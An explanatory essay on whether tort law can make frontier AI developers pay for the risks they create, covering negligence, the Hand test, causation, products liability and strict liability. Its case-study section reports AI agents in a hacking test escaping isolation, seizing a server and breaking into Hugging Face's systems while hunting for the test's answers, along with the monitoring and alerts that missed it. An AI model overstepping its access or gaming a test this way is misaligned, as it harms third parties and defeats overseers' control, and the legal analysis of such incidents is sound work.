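# Legal liability and catastrophic AI risk: whether the law can make developers bear the cost of the dangers they create

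## How liability is meant to put a price on risk

Legal liability is the duty to answer in court for harm, usually by paying money to the person who suffered it. When an AI system injures someone or destroys property, tort law mostly governs who is liable. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured party can sue for money or a court order. Examples include careless driving, trespass and medical malpractice. In English-speaking countries, judges made most of this law, case by case. It covers nearly every risky activity by default, so it already applies to AI companies even where no legislature has passed a law on AI.

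Legal scholars disagree about whether tort law can also limit the largest risks created by frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general AI models. These risks include catastrophes, meaning losses too large for the responsible firm and its insurers to pay, with human extinction as the extreme case. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make liability the main instrument of AI policy. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give it a supporting role. Both papers start from the economic premise that a firm takes better care when it must pay for the harm it causes.

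### Harm to people outside the deal

When a developer sells a customer access to a model, each weighs its own costs and benefits. If the model then harms someone else, the price doesn't reflect that person's loss. Economists call such a loss an externality, which is a cost of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. To internalise a cost is to bear it oneself, and so to count it when deciding what to do. Weil (2024) argues in *The limits of liability* that developers of advanced AI and their customers collect most of the benefits, while third parties who had no choice carry most of the risk.

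Van der Merwe and colleagues sketch three ways this could happen. In the first, researchers testing a new model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he could not have built alone. The victims may never have dealt with the developer, and the same can be true when the harm is physical injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a psychotic man who kills his mother after a chatbot endorses his delusion that she is conspiring to kill him. First County Bank made similar allegations in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in December 2025.

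Customers have some protection that strangers lack. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that customers who fully understand a product's dangers will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even if no court gets involved. Strangers can't apply this pressure because they aren't buying anything. Customers often don't understand the dangers, and then liability can help protect them too.

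In principle, the strangers could strike their own deal with the developer. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, goes through the textbook case of a steam railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. Suppose the cheapest fix is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. If the railway must pay for fires, it will pay the farmer to plant clover; if it need not, the farmer will plant clover to save his own harvest. The Coase theorem predicts this shared outcome, assuming that bargaining costs nothing and that everyone finds the best contract. Wentworth argues that these assumptions fail quickly in practice. With AI they fail almost at once, because the developer would have to bargain with everybody who has a computer or a bank account, most of whom cannot know in advance that a particular model will hurt them. Tort law requires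 no such contract because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues note, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

Weil thinks lawsuits are better suited to AI than to climate change. The harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter, so a tax works better. With AI, a tax is hard to set because nobody can say how much risk a given training run adds, but he expects that when harm does occur, it can more often be traced to a specific system and its developers.

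### Two rules and two kinds of damages

Courts can use either of two basic rules to decide who pays for harm. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however much care they took, while under negligence they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Courts ordinarily apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as blasting. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present.

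Damages also come in two kinds. Compensatory damages cover the claimant's actual loss. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that in theory they should leave the claimant indifferent between being injured and compensated, and never being injured at all. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, and American courts generally reserve them for malice or recklessness. Economists also see them as a way to make up for cases in which injurers escape liability. If injurers escape half the time, doubling the damages in successful cases makes the average payment equal to the harm.

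Shavell argues that compensating victims cannot be the main justification for liability, because insurance does the same job far more cheaply. By several estimates, the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and the parties' time for every dollar that reaches a victim. But insurance for victims cannot change how the injurer behaves. On this view, the case for liability rests on its effect on the decisions a firm makes before anyone is hurt. Weil accordingly puts more weight on a firm's expectation of paying than on the awards themselves.

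### The accident model

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, sets out the standard model. A firm spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. An accident does harm *h*. The cost to society is the money spent on care plus the harm to be expected on average:

*x + p(x)h*

The best level of care, written *x\**, minimizes this sum. If care comes in small steps, that means spending until the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

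In Shavell's example, an accident costs 100. With no care, its probability is 15%, so the expected total cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents. The goal is the lowest total cost rather than zero risk, so a firm facing the right price may sensibly go on doing something dangerous. Wentworth makes the same point about his railway, which will keep running and pay for the burnt crops if the trains are worth more than what the fires destroy, and will otherwise close.

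This simple model assumes that firms are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 10% chance of paying $100,000 the same as a certain bill of $10,000. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, also left out legal expenses and how wealth is distributed. The model doesn't count benefits to outsiders either, which Ramakrishnan considers a serious omission for a technology with as many uses as AI.

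In a hypothetical example, an AI developer plans a release with a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, so the expected harm is $100 million. A safeguard costing $50 million would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected harm to $40 million. Because the safeguard removes $60 million of expected harm, society comes out $10 million ahead if the firm buys it. Whether the firm will buy it depends on who pays for the harm.

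| Expected cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | $100 million | $90 million | Buy |
| To the firm, no liability | $0 | $50 million | Do not buy |
| To the firm, strict liability | $100 million | $90 million | Buy |
| To the firm, negligence | $100 million | $50 million | Buy |

A firm that never pays for harm bears only the cost of a safeguard, so it declines to buy one. Under strict liability, a solvent firm pays for its own care and for all the harm it causes. Its costs are then *x + p(x)h*, which is the sum society wants to minimise, so it chooses *x\** out of self-interest. The court only has to establish that the firm caused the harm and how large the harm was, and doesn't need to know anything about safeguards.

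### Negligence and the Hand test

Negligence also leads firms to take optimal care. Suppose courts set the standard of reasonable care at *x\**. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing for accidents, so it pays only *x\**, and spending more would be a waste. A firm that falls short expects to pay *x + p(x)h*, which is at least *x\* + p(x\*)h* and therefore more than *x\** alone. Shavell credits a 1973 article by John Brown with the first proof that both rules lead to optimal care.

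For this to work a court has to find *x\**, or something near it. The best-known formula for doing so comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had readjusted her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Was the barge's owner careless too? Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), answered that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the injury if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is negligent if

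*B < PL*

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

For the developer, *B* is $50 million and *PL*, read literally, is the full $100 million of expected harm. But the safeguard leaves a 0.4% chance of disaster in place, so the accident model compares its cost with the $60 million of expected harm that it removes. The firm is negligent for leaving the safeguard out under either reading. The two readings would give different results if a safeguard with the same effect cost $80 million. Under the literal formula, a firm would be negligent for omitting it, even though it would cost society more than it saved.

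Shavell claims that courts tend to demand more care when harm is more likely, larger or easier to prevent, which is roughly what they would do if they were trying to minimise total cost. He does not suppose that judges and juries calculate this minimum, and Hand put no figures into his formula.

The two rules can lead to different decisions when the firm expects to pay for less than the full harm. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer only $10 million overall, so the firm will not buy it if it expects to pay for less than five sixths of the harm it does. Under negligence, buying the safeguard removes the firm's liability entirely and saves it $50 million, so the firm will still buy it if it expects to pay for at least half of the harm. However, negligence requires the court to work out which precautions were available, what they cost and how well they worked. It also gives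 a developer no reason to improve anything the court will not examine, whereas strict liability gives it a reason to address everything that affects the risk, including how much of the dangerous activity it undertakes.

### What the argument depends on

The promise that a developer will choose the right level of care holds only if four things are true.

A court must hold the developer liable, which requires a victim who knows what happened and can prove it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who never learns that a criminal used an AI system to steal their bank login. If victims of the $10 billion harm could win only half the time, the safeguard would be worth $30 million to a strictly liable firm, which would not spend $50 million on it.

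The developer must be able to pay, since a firm with $2 billion to its name cannot lose $10 billion.

For liability to put a price on risk, payment must also come due in time. Tort suits can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and some harms would never lead to one. Weil gives extinction and any disaster disruptive enough to stop the courts from working as examples. He calls such harms practically non-compensable, and he also applies the term to losses too large for any firm or insurer to cover.

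Finally, the developer must respond to the damages it expects to pay. Ramakrishnan finds the assumption of rational self-interest most plausible for sophisticated companies, and thinks even imperfectly rational ones would react to stakes this large. But a firm acts on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose its managers believe the true chances are a tenth of those in the example, or 0.1% without the safeguard and 0.04% with it. They will expect the safeguard to save them $6 million in damages and will decline to buy it, even if they are certain a court would make them pay in full.

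## What an injured party must prove against an AI developer today

A person hurt by an AI system in the United States can usually sue its developer for negligence. To win, the claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of the harm, that it was also a proximate cause (close enough to the harm for the developer to be held responsible), and that the damage is of a kind for which courts award money. Each fact must be more likely true than not, and a claimant who fails on any element loses.

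Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explained these rules to developers and policymakers in a 2024 RAND primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. In 2026 Ramakrishnan listed a dozen tort suits over general-purpose models, but nearly all his citations are to complaints, which contain only the plaintiff's allegations. Much of what follows is therefore a prediction of how courts will apply old rules.

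### Duty

Judges decide whether a duty of care exists, often before the claimant has seen any of the developer's internal documents. The duty is broad when a company's own conduct threatens people's bodies or property. But courts in some states recognise a duty only if the harm was foreseeable, and whether it was foreseeable can depend on how one describes it.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a home's appliances. While the resident sleeps, it switches on the stove and starts a fire. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted this, while the resident will say that an agent controlling a stove posed an obvious risk of burning someone. Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, wants judges to use the broader description at this stage. They would treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may physically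 injure people through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), malfunction or misuse. They would consider the details of the particular accident later, when deciding breach and proximate cause.

He justifies this by what he calls abstraction choices, meaning developers' decisions to use designs that perform well but are hard to understand or predict. He argues that developers who make that choice shouldn't escape liability because the results were unpredictable. This is persuasive where a more predictable design was available. But developers of the most capable models can reply that nobody knows how to build an equally capable system that people understand. If so, their only real choice was whether to build the model at all, and negligence law handles that choice badly.

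Victims face a separate problem when a criminal has misused the model, because courts generally impose no duty to protect someone from another person's crime unless there is a special relationship, such as a landlord's with a tenant. The developer will argue that it merely failed to stop the criminal. The victim will answer that the developer created the risk by building and releasing the model, and therefore owed a duty of care.

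The best-known ruling on duty so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal trial judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a negligence claim against a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The ruling decided little for other cases, because at that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. According to Ramakrishnan, the parties in this case and four related ones agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

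### Breach and the missing precaution

To prove breach, the claimant has to name a precaution the developer should have taken, such as running a test it skipped, adding a filter it left out or responding to an alarm its staff ignored. A court can't apply Hand's formula without a specific precaution.

An injured party rarely succeeds by arguing that the developer should not have built the model at all, because the court would have to decide, from evidence about one accident, that a general-purpose model does more harm than good across all its uses. Courts usually judge how a firm carries out an activity and let the firm or the legislature decide whether the firm should do it at all. A claimant has a better chance with a narrower argument, such as that the developer should have delayed release by a month to finish testing, or should have sold access to the model through its own servers instead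 of publishing it.

The need to prove negligence leaves a gap where the danger may be greatest. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe, a developer can take every known precaution, cause a disaster and owe nothing. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls this requirement one of the two main failings of current law and proposes replacing it with strict liability for advanced AI.

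Following industry practice helps a developer but does not guarantee that it will win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for two barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Most owners did not supply radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a claimant may need to point to just one competitor that already takes the precaution.

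It is hard for an outsider to identify which precaution a developer failed to take. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) criticize many AI labs for disclosing too little about their safety measures, testing and governance. A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over documents, but usually only after the claimant has alleged enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

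Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a rule from product cases, in which a jury may sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself. He would let a case reach the jury without further evidence of breach if the model did something closely analogous to a crime, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. Courts have not yet adopted this rule for AI, and a jury applying it could still find that the developer had been careful.

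### Factual cause

The claimant must next show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had taken the precaution. Take the earlier example of a $50 million safeguard that lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.4%. Suppose the developer leaves it out, the disaster happens, and there is no other evidence about the cause. The chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is

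*(1 − 0.4) / 1 = 60%*

which is more likely than not, so the claimant succeeds.

A weaker safeguard might cost $30 million and lower the chance only to 0.6%. It removes $40 million of expected harm, so a careful developer would buy it. But it would have prevented only 40% of the disasters that happen without it, so on the same kind of evidence every claimant loses. The developer saves $30 million by being careless. More generally, if *p₀* is the risk without the precaution and *p₁* the risk with it, statistical evidence alone is enough only when

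*(p₀ − p₁) / p₀ > ½*

or, put simply, when the precaution would have more than halved the risk.

Evidence about the accident can change this result. For example, a log might show that the model took the exact step the missing filter would have blocked. Some states also compensate patients for a chance of recovery lost through a doctor's mistake, though courts have mostly limited that rule to medicine.

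An injured party faces a trade-off in choosing which precaution to argue the developer should have taken. They can easily show that the developer should have bought a cheap filter, but it is harder to show that the filter would have prevented the disaster. Never building the model would certainly have prevented it, but a court is unlikely to treat that as a precaution the developer had to take.

Causation is even harder to prove when someone has misused the model. A developer whose model helped someone write a computer worm can argue that the attacker would have got the same help from a rival's model or from public websites. The victim then has to prove that the attacker would not have succeeded without the developer's model.

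### Misuse, open weights and proximate cause

Even if a developer's carelessness was a factual cause of the harm, the developer is liable only for the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. Someone who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if it goes off, but not if the child drops it on her foot and breaks a toe, because the risk of her dropping it isn't what made handing it over careless.

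Courts once tended to treat a third party's deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Many now hold the defendant liable if the risk of that crime was the reason the defendant should have taken care. A developer that skips tests for whether its model helps people build weapons would struggle to argue that a weapon built with that help is unrelated to its failure to test. But judges differ over how foreseeable the crime must be, and developers will describe it as narrowly as they can to make it seem less foreseeable.

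Two complaints show how claimants frame misuse. In *St. Clair v. xAI*, according to National Law Review, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued the developer but not the users. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence before his arrest. The claimant pleads negligence, design defect and failure to warn.

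Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, adds further steps between the developer and the harm. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or take the model back. If a criminal uses a version that a stranger modified, the developer will blame the stranger. The claimant can reply that people routinely remove safeguards from open models, so the developer should have tested the model on the assumption that someone would. Under Hand's formula, though, the burden of keeping the weights private includes the benefits that researchers and businesses would lose, so two courts could reasonably disagree about the same release.

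Legal scholars have proposed ways to hold developers liable even when an AI system's exact behavior was unpredictable. Abungu reports that Weil would find proximate cause if the developer could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific injury. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft, would have courts consider whether each actor behaved responsibly given what it knew of the system's tendencies. That test suits AI well because a developer may have seen a model cheat many times and still be unable to predict how it will cheat next.

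### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and Ramakrishnan notes that it is now part of the state's Civil Code.

The law does not make developers strictly liable. The claimant still has to prove every element of negligence. A developer can no longer escape liability just by arguing that the model did the harm, but it can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the harm or that no reasonable developer would have expected the model to act as it did.

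The law also doesn't settle who should pay when a developer's model causes harm while another company is operating it. In another of Abungu's examples, a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. If the agent makes the same mistake in every hospital, the developer can probably fix it most cheaply. If it made the mistake because this hospital gave it out-of-date records and let nobody check the list, the hospital was better placed to prevent the death. In a negligence case, the court can examine both defendants' precautions, and in most states a jury can divide the damages between them. The claimant may struggle to find out which defendant was at fault.

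### Damage that courts do not compensate

A claimant can prove carelessness and causation and still recover nothing, because negligence law mainly protects people from bodily injury and property damage. Courts often refuse to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own person or property. After a 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of households from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income, and California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019. One reason courts give is that such losses spread so far through an economy that liability would have no clear limit.

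A large AI-driven cyberattack could do most of its harm in this form. If a model disabled a payment network, shops across the country would lose sales without anyone touching their property. The developer might then owe only a small part of the total, too little to make the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example worth buying.

Ramakrishnan describes a related gap. Suppose a developer's negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. A human salesman would be liable for fraud, but the AI cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. The developer did not intend the fraud, and it generally has no duty to take care against causing purely financial loss, so the customer has nobody to sue. The same gap exists if a chatbot behaves sexually toward a child and causes severe distress without physical injury.

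Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Some scholars would go further and treat the developer like an employer, who is automatically liable for wrongs employees commit on the job. Ramakrishnan doubts that this can work for AI. One difficulty is that a court would need a standard for deciding when a model, as opposed to its developer, had behaved negligently.

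### Is a model a product?

Some claimants try to avoid these problems by suing under products liability, which makes commercial sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco, pleads both strict liability and negligence, each based on defective design and missing warnings.

It is unclear whether a model counts as a product. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no law exempts software from liability in general. But according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and ordinary negligence rules govern services. The judge in *Garcia* allowed product claims about the chatbot app's design but distinguished them from complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling came from one federal trial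 judge applying Florida law, and the case settled, so the question remains open.

Even if a court treats an AI system as a product, strict liability may help the claimant less than its name suggests. Many courts find a design defective only if its risks outweigh its usefulness and a reasonable alternative design existed, so the claimant has to identify a better design, much as she would identify a missed precaution in a negligence case. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A claimant can meet that test more easily when a chatbot encourages a child to harm himself than when a model finds an obscure flaw in a bank's software, because consumers have no settled expectations about the second.

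Products liability also depends on a sale or some other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan argues that it will therefore not cover harm from models a company uses only internally, from stolen weights, or from many open-source releases. Negligence covers all of these. The limit on products liability is serious for catastrophic risk because a developer's most capable model may be one it has never sold.

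The American Law Institute is preparing more guidance for judges on civil liability for AI. The institute is a private body, but courts often follow its summaries of the law. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the project, and Ramakrishnan is one of the scholars drafting it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left off the safeguards that normally block such behavior to measure the models' full ability. The agents were looking for the answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

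The dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in earlier research runs get onto the internet. Around this time an internal OpenAI team notices some forbidden access. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a run of the same hacking test. They advise that it need not stop. |
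| July 5 | A second alert reveals that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI takes it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents get onto the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own agents and informs Hugging Face. It tells the public the next day. |

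If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. OpenAI could not say that it had merely failed to stop a criminal, because its own tests created the risk. Hugging Face would still have to show a threat to its property and not just to its finances. Abungu's proposal would not help, because it covers only personal injury. Ramakrishnan's might, since hacking is a crime when a person does it. But he writes about releasing agents, so a court would have to extend the duty to internal tests.

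To show breach, Hugging Face could name several precautions that OpenAI should have taken. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it now uses, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It was already using such monitoring at the time, mainly on internal coding work. Hugging Face could also argue that OpenAI should have stopped the tests after the June alert, or kept them off for longer after July 5.

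The injured party would have a weaker case if it argued that OpenAI should have left the normal safeguards on. A test of what a model can do without safeguards has to run without them, so this comes close to arguing that OpenAI shouldn't have run the test. OpenAI could have used monitoring and better isolation and still run the same test.

OpenAI would answer that it ran the tests in an isolated environment, that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that it had fixed the problems it found on July 5 before restarting. It concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but a court has to judge the precautions by what OpenAI knew or should have known at the time. Federal and California evidence rules would also bar a claimant from using safety measures OpenAI took after the incident to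 prove negligence. She may be able to use them for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if OpenAI denies it.

Lawfare observed that OpenAI's first account did not describe the failure as negligence. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the word "rogue" because it distracts from the company's test design and its managers' decisions. Their point fits negligence law well because the claimant must show that a decision by the company was at fault, whatever the model did.

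Part of factual cause would be easy to prove. The stolen credentials that OpenAI found matched the ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and neither company disputes whose agents broke in. Most victims would not have such evidence. Hugging Face had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model was involved until OpenAI contacted it.

Hugging Face would find it harder to prove that an earlier alert would have changed anything, because in June OpenAI staff received an alert, traced it to the test and let the test continue. Hugging Face would have a stronger argument that OpenAI needed both the monitoring and a rule for stopping. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

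On proximate cause, OpenAI describes the incident narrowly, as an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A broader description is that agents trained to break into computers might break into a third party's computer, which is the danger the isolated environment was there to prevent. The record from May also helps Hugging Face, because agents in other research work had already used exposed credentials to write to its site, although OpenAI has found no evidence of a connection with the July break-in. A court would still need to know how much of this OpenAI understood before July 8. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' communications with one another.

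Damage may be the weakest part of the claim. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, but it found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It could argue that a machine it has to wipe and rebuild is damaged property, while OpenAI could argue that nothing broke and that the loss consists of staff time and fees. Courts have disagreed in insurance disputes about whether corrupted data counts as property damage.

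The company has not made these arguments in court. TechSpot reported that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not suing and had called on OpenAI to publish full records of what the models did and to commit computing power to building defenses. An injured company may have good commercial reasons to ask for these things rather than damages, but then other developers have no damages award from which to judge what such an accident costs.

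On September 29, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the suit that Lotz reports. The group accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of breaking California's computer-access law, and says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident. It wants a court order restricting how OpenAI develops its agents. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

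The computer-access claim depends on what people at OpenAI knew. The group alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". Mondaq notes that the federal hacking statute poses a similar obstacle because it requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack anyone. A negligence claim would not require intent, but the group has not brought one. Its case could change how OpenAI runs its tests without settling whether a developer must pay for damage its agents cause.

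## Strict liability for advanced AI

If a court decided that OpenAI had taken reasonable care before its agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would bear its own losses. Under strict liability, OpenAI would have to pay anyway if its agents caused a kind of harm that the rule covers. Weil proposes this rule for advanced AI and would prefer a legislature to adopt it, so that developers know their liability before the first large case reaches a court.

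### Harm that careful developers cause

Negligence law leaves the cost of reasonable risks with the victims. In the running example, a developer that buys the $50 million safeguard has taken reasonable care, so strangers bear the remaining $40 million of expected harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a developer that runs all the standard tests before releasing a model. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil expects the developer to escape liability, probably even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

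Weil also wants developers to look for new precautions. Negligence law requires only established ones, but a strictly liable developer benefits from reducing harm even if it uses a technique unknown to courts and competitors.

Weil adds that strict liability spares courts from judging highly technical precautions. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. If the firm must pay for any accident, it will weigh the price of a new crane against the accidents it would prevent. Under negligence, the firm may keep the old crane, because an injured person would struggle to prove that it needed replacing. A frontier developer makes many similar decisions, such as how long to test a model or when to stop a training run, and knows far more about them than a judge does.

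Ramakrishnan considers this worry exaggerated. Courts judge car makers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and they could judge AI developers the same way without understanding what happens inside a model. He adds that claimants who must prove fault have a reason to uncover what a company knew, and that the bad publicity may deter it more than the damages. His argument seems right for obvious failures, such as ignoring an alarm, but less convincing when a court must decide whether a third month of testing would have been worth the money. Strict liability doesn't remove every technical dispute either, since the claimant still has to prove that the model caused the harm.

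### Care levels and activity levels

Economists distinguish a firm's care level, which is how carefully it does something, from its activity level, which is how much of it the firm does. Weil explains the difference with his own driving. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A careful driver therefore pays nothing for the risk of an unnecessary trip. Under strict liability he would pay for any harm he caused, so he would have a reason to skip the trip.

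A developer's activity level includes how many models it trains and whether it releases them. Suppose the release in the running example would earn $75 million before the developer pays for safety. The developer buys the $50 million safeguard, and no further precaution is worth its cost. The developer has met the Hand test, but the release still does more expected harm than good.

| | Do not release | Release with the safeguard |
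|---|---|---|
| Net gain to society | $0 | 75 − 50 − 40 = −$15 million |
| Net gain to the firm, negligence | $0 | 75 − 50 = +$25 million |
| Net gain to the firm, strict liability | $0 | 75 − 50 − 40 = −$15 million |

The firm releases the model under negligence but not under strict liability. The example assumes that the firm could pay the full $10 billion and that its earnings capture all the benefits of the release. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI.

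Ramakrishnan objects that negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, without mentioning activity levels. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it argued in its defense that nobody could have made its model safe.

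He is probably right about reckless releases. The release in the table is a harder case, because the developer took every worthwhile precaution and society is only slightly worse off. To win, a claimant would have to prove that the model's risks slightly outweighed its benefits to all its users. Strict liability would affect this kind of decision without requiring that proof.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

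American courts already impose strict liability for activities they call abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir burst through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords made the reservoir's owner pay although he was not at fault.

Courts in the United States take their tests for strict liability largely from the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. The first Restatement, from 1938, used the word "ultrahazardous" for an activity that carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and that was not "a matter of common usage" (*Koos v. Roth*, an Oregon case). The second, from 1977, replaced this definition with six factors for courts to weigh together (reprinted in Sykes 2007). The table applies these factors to frontier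 AI.

| Factor | Training and internal testing | Release to the public |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Uncertain, though OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company during a test | Stronger, because far more people use the model |
| Harm likely to be great | Disputed | Disputed |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Arguable, but isolation and monitoring could prevent some accidents | Favours strict liability, because users find ways around safeguards |
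| Not in common usage | Favours strict liability, because few firms can do it | Weaker, because many people use the models |
| Unsuitable for its location | Little help | Little help |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Depends on how likely catastrophe is | Weighs against strict liability for most models |

Blasting is less dangerous in a desert than in a city, but moving a data centre to the desert would not make an AI agent with internet access any safer.

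The third Restatement has a shorter test. According to Shavell, the activity must create a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Simons (2009) notes in *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* that the activity's value is no longer a direct factor.

In a reply to a critic on an online forum, Weil says training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. He expects the dispute to be about whether the risk is highly significant. He believes it is, but accepts that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would substantially change the law, and that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically probably wouldn't make that change. Courts can rely on a long record of accidents when they classify blasting, but they have no comparable record of AI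 catastrophes, and experts disagree about how likely one is.

The July 2026 break-ins gave supporters of strict liability a more concrete example. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published in Tech Policy Press, Porcaro (2026) counts at least four breaches by OpenAI's models. He bases his argument on developers' own statements that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that safeguards will never be perfect. If so, advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that care cannot fully remove. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for all of any harm, so the victim could collect from either.

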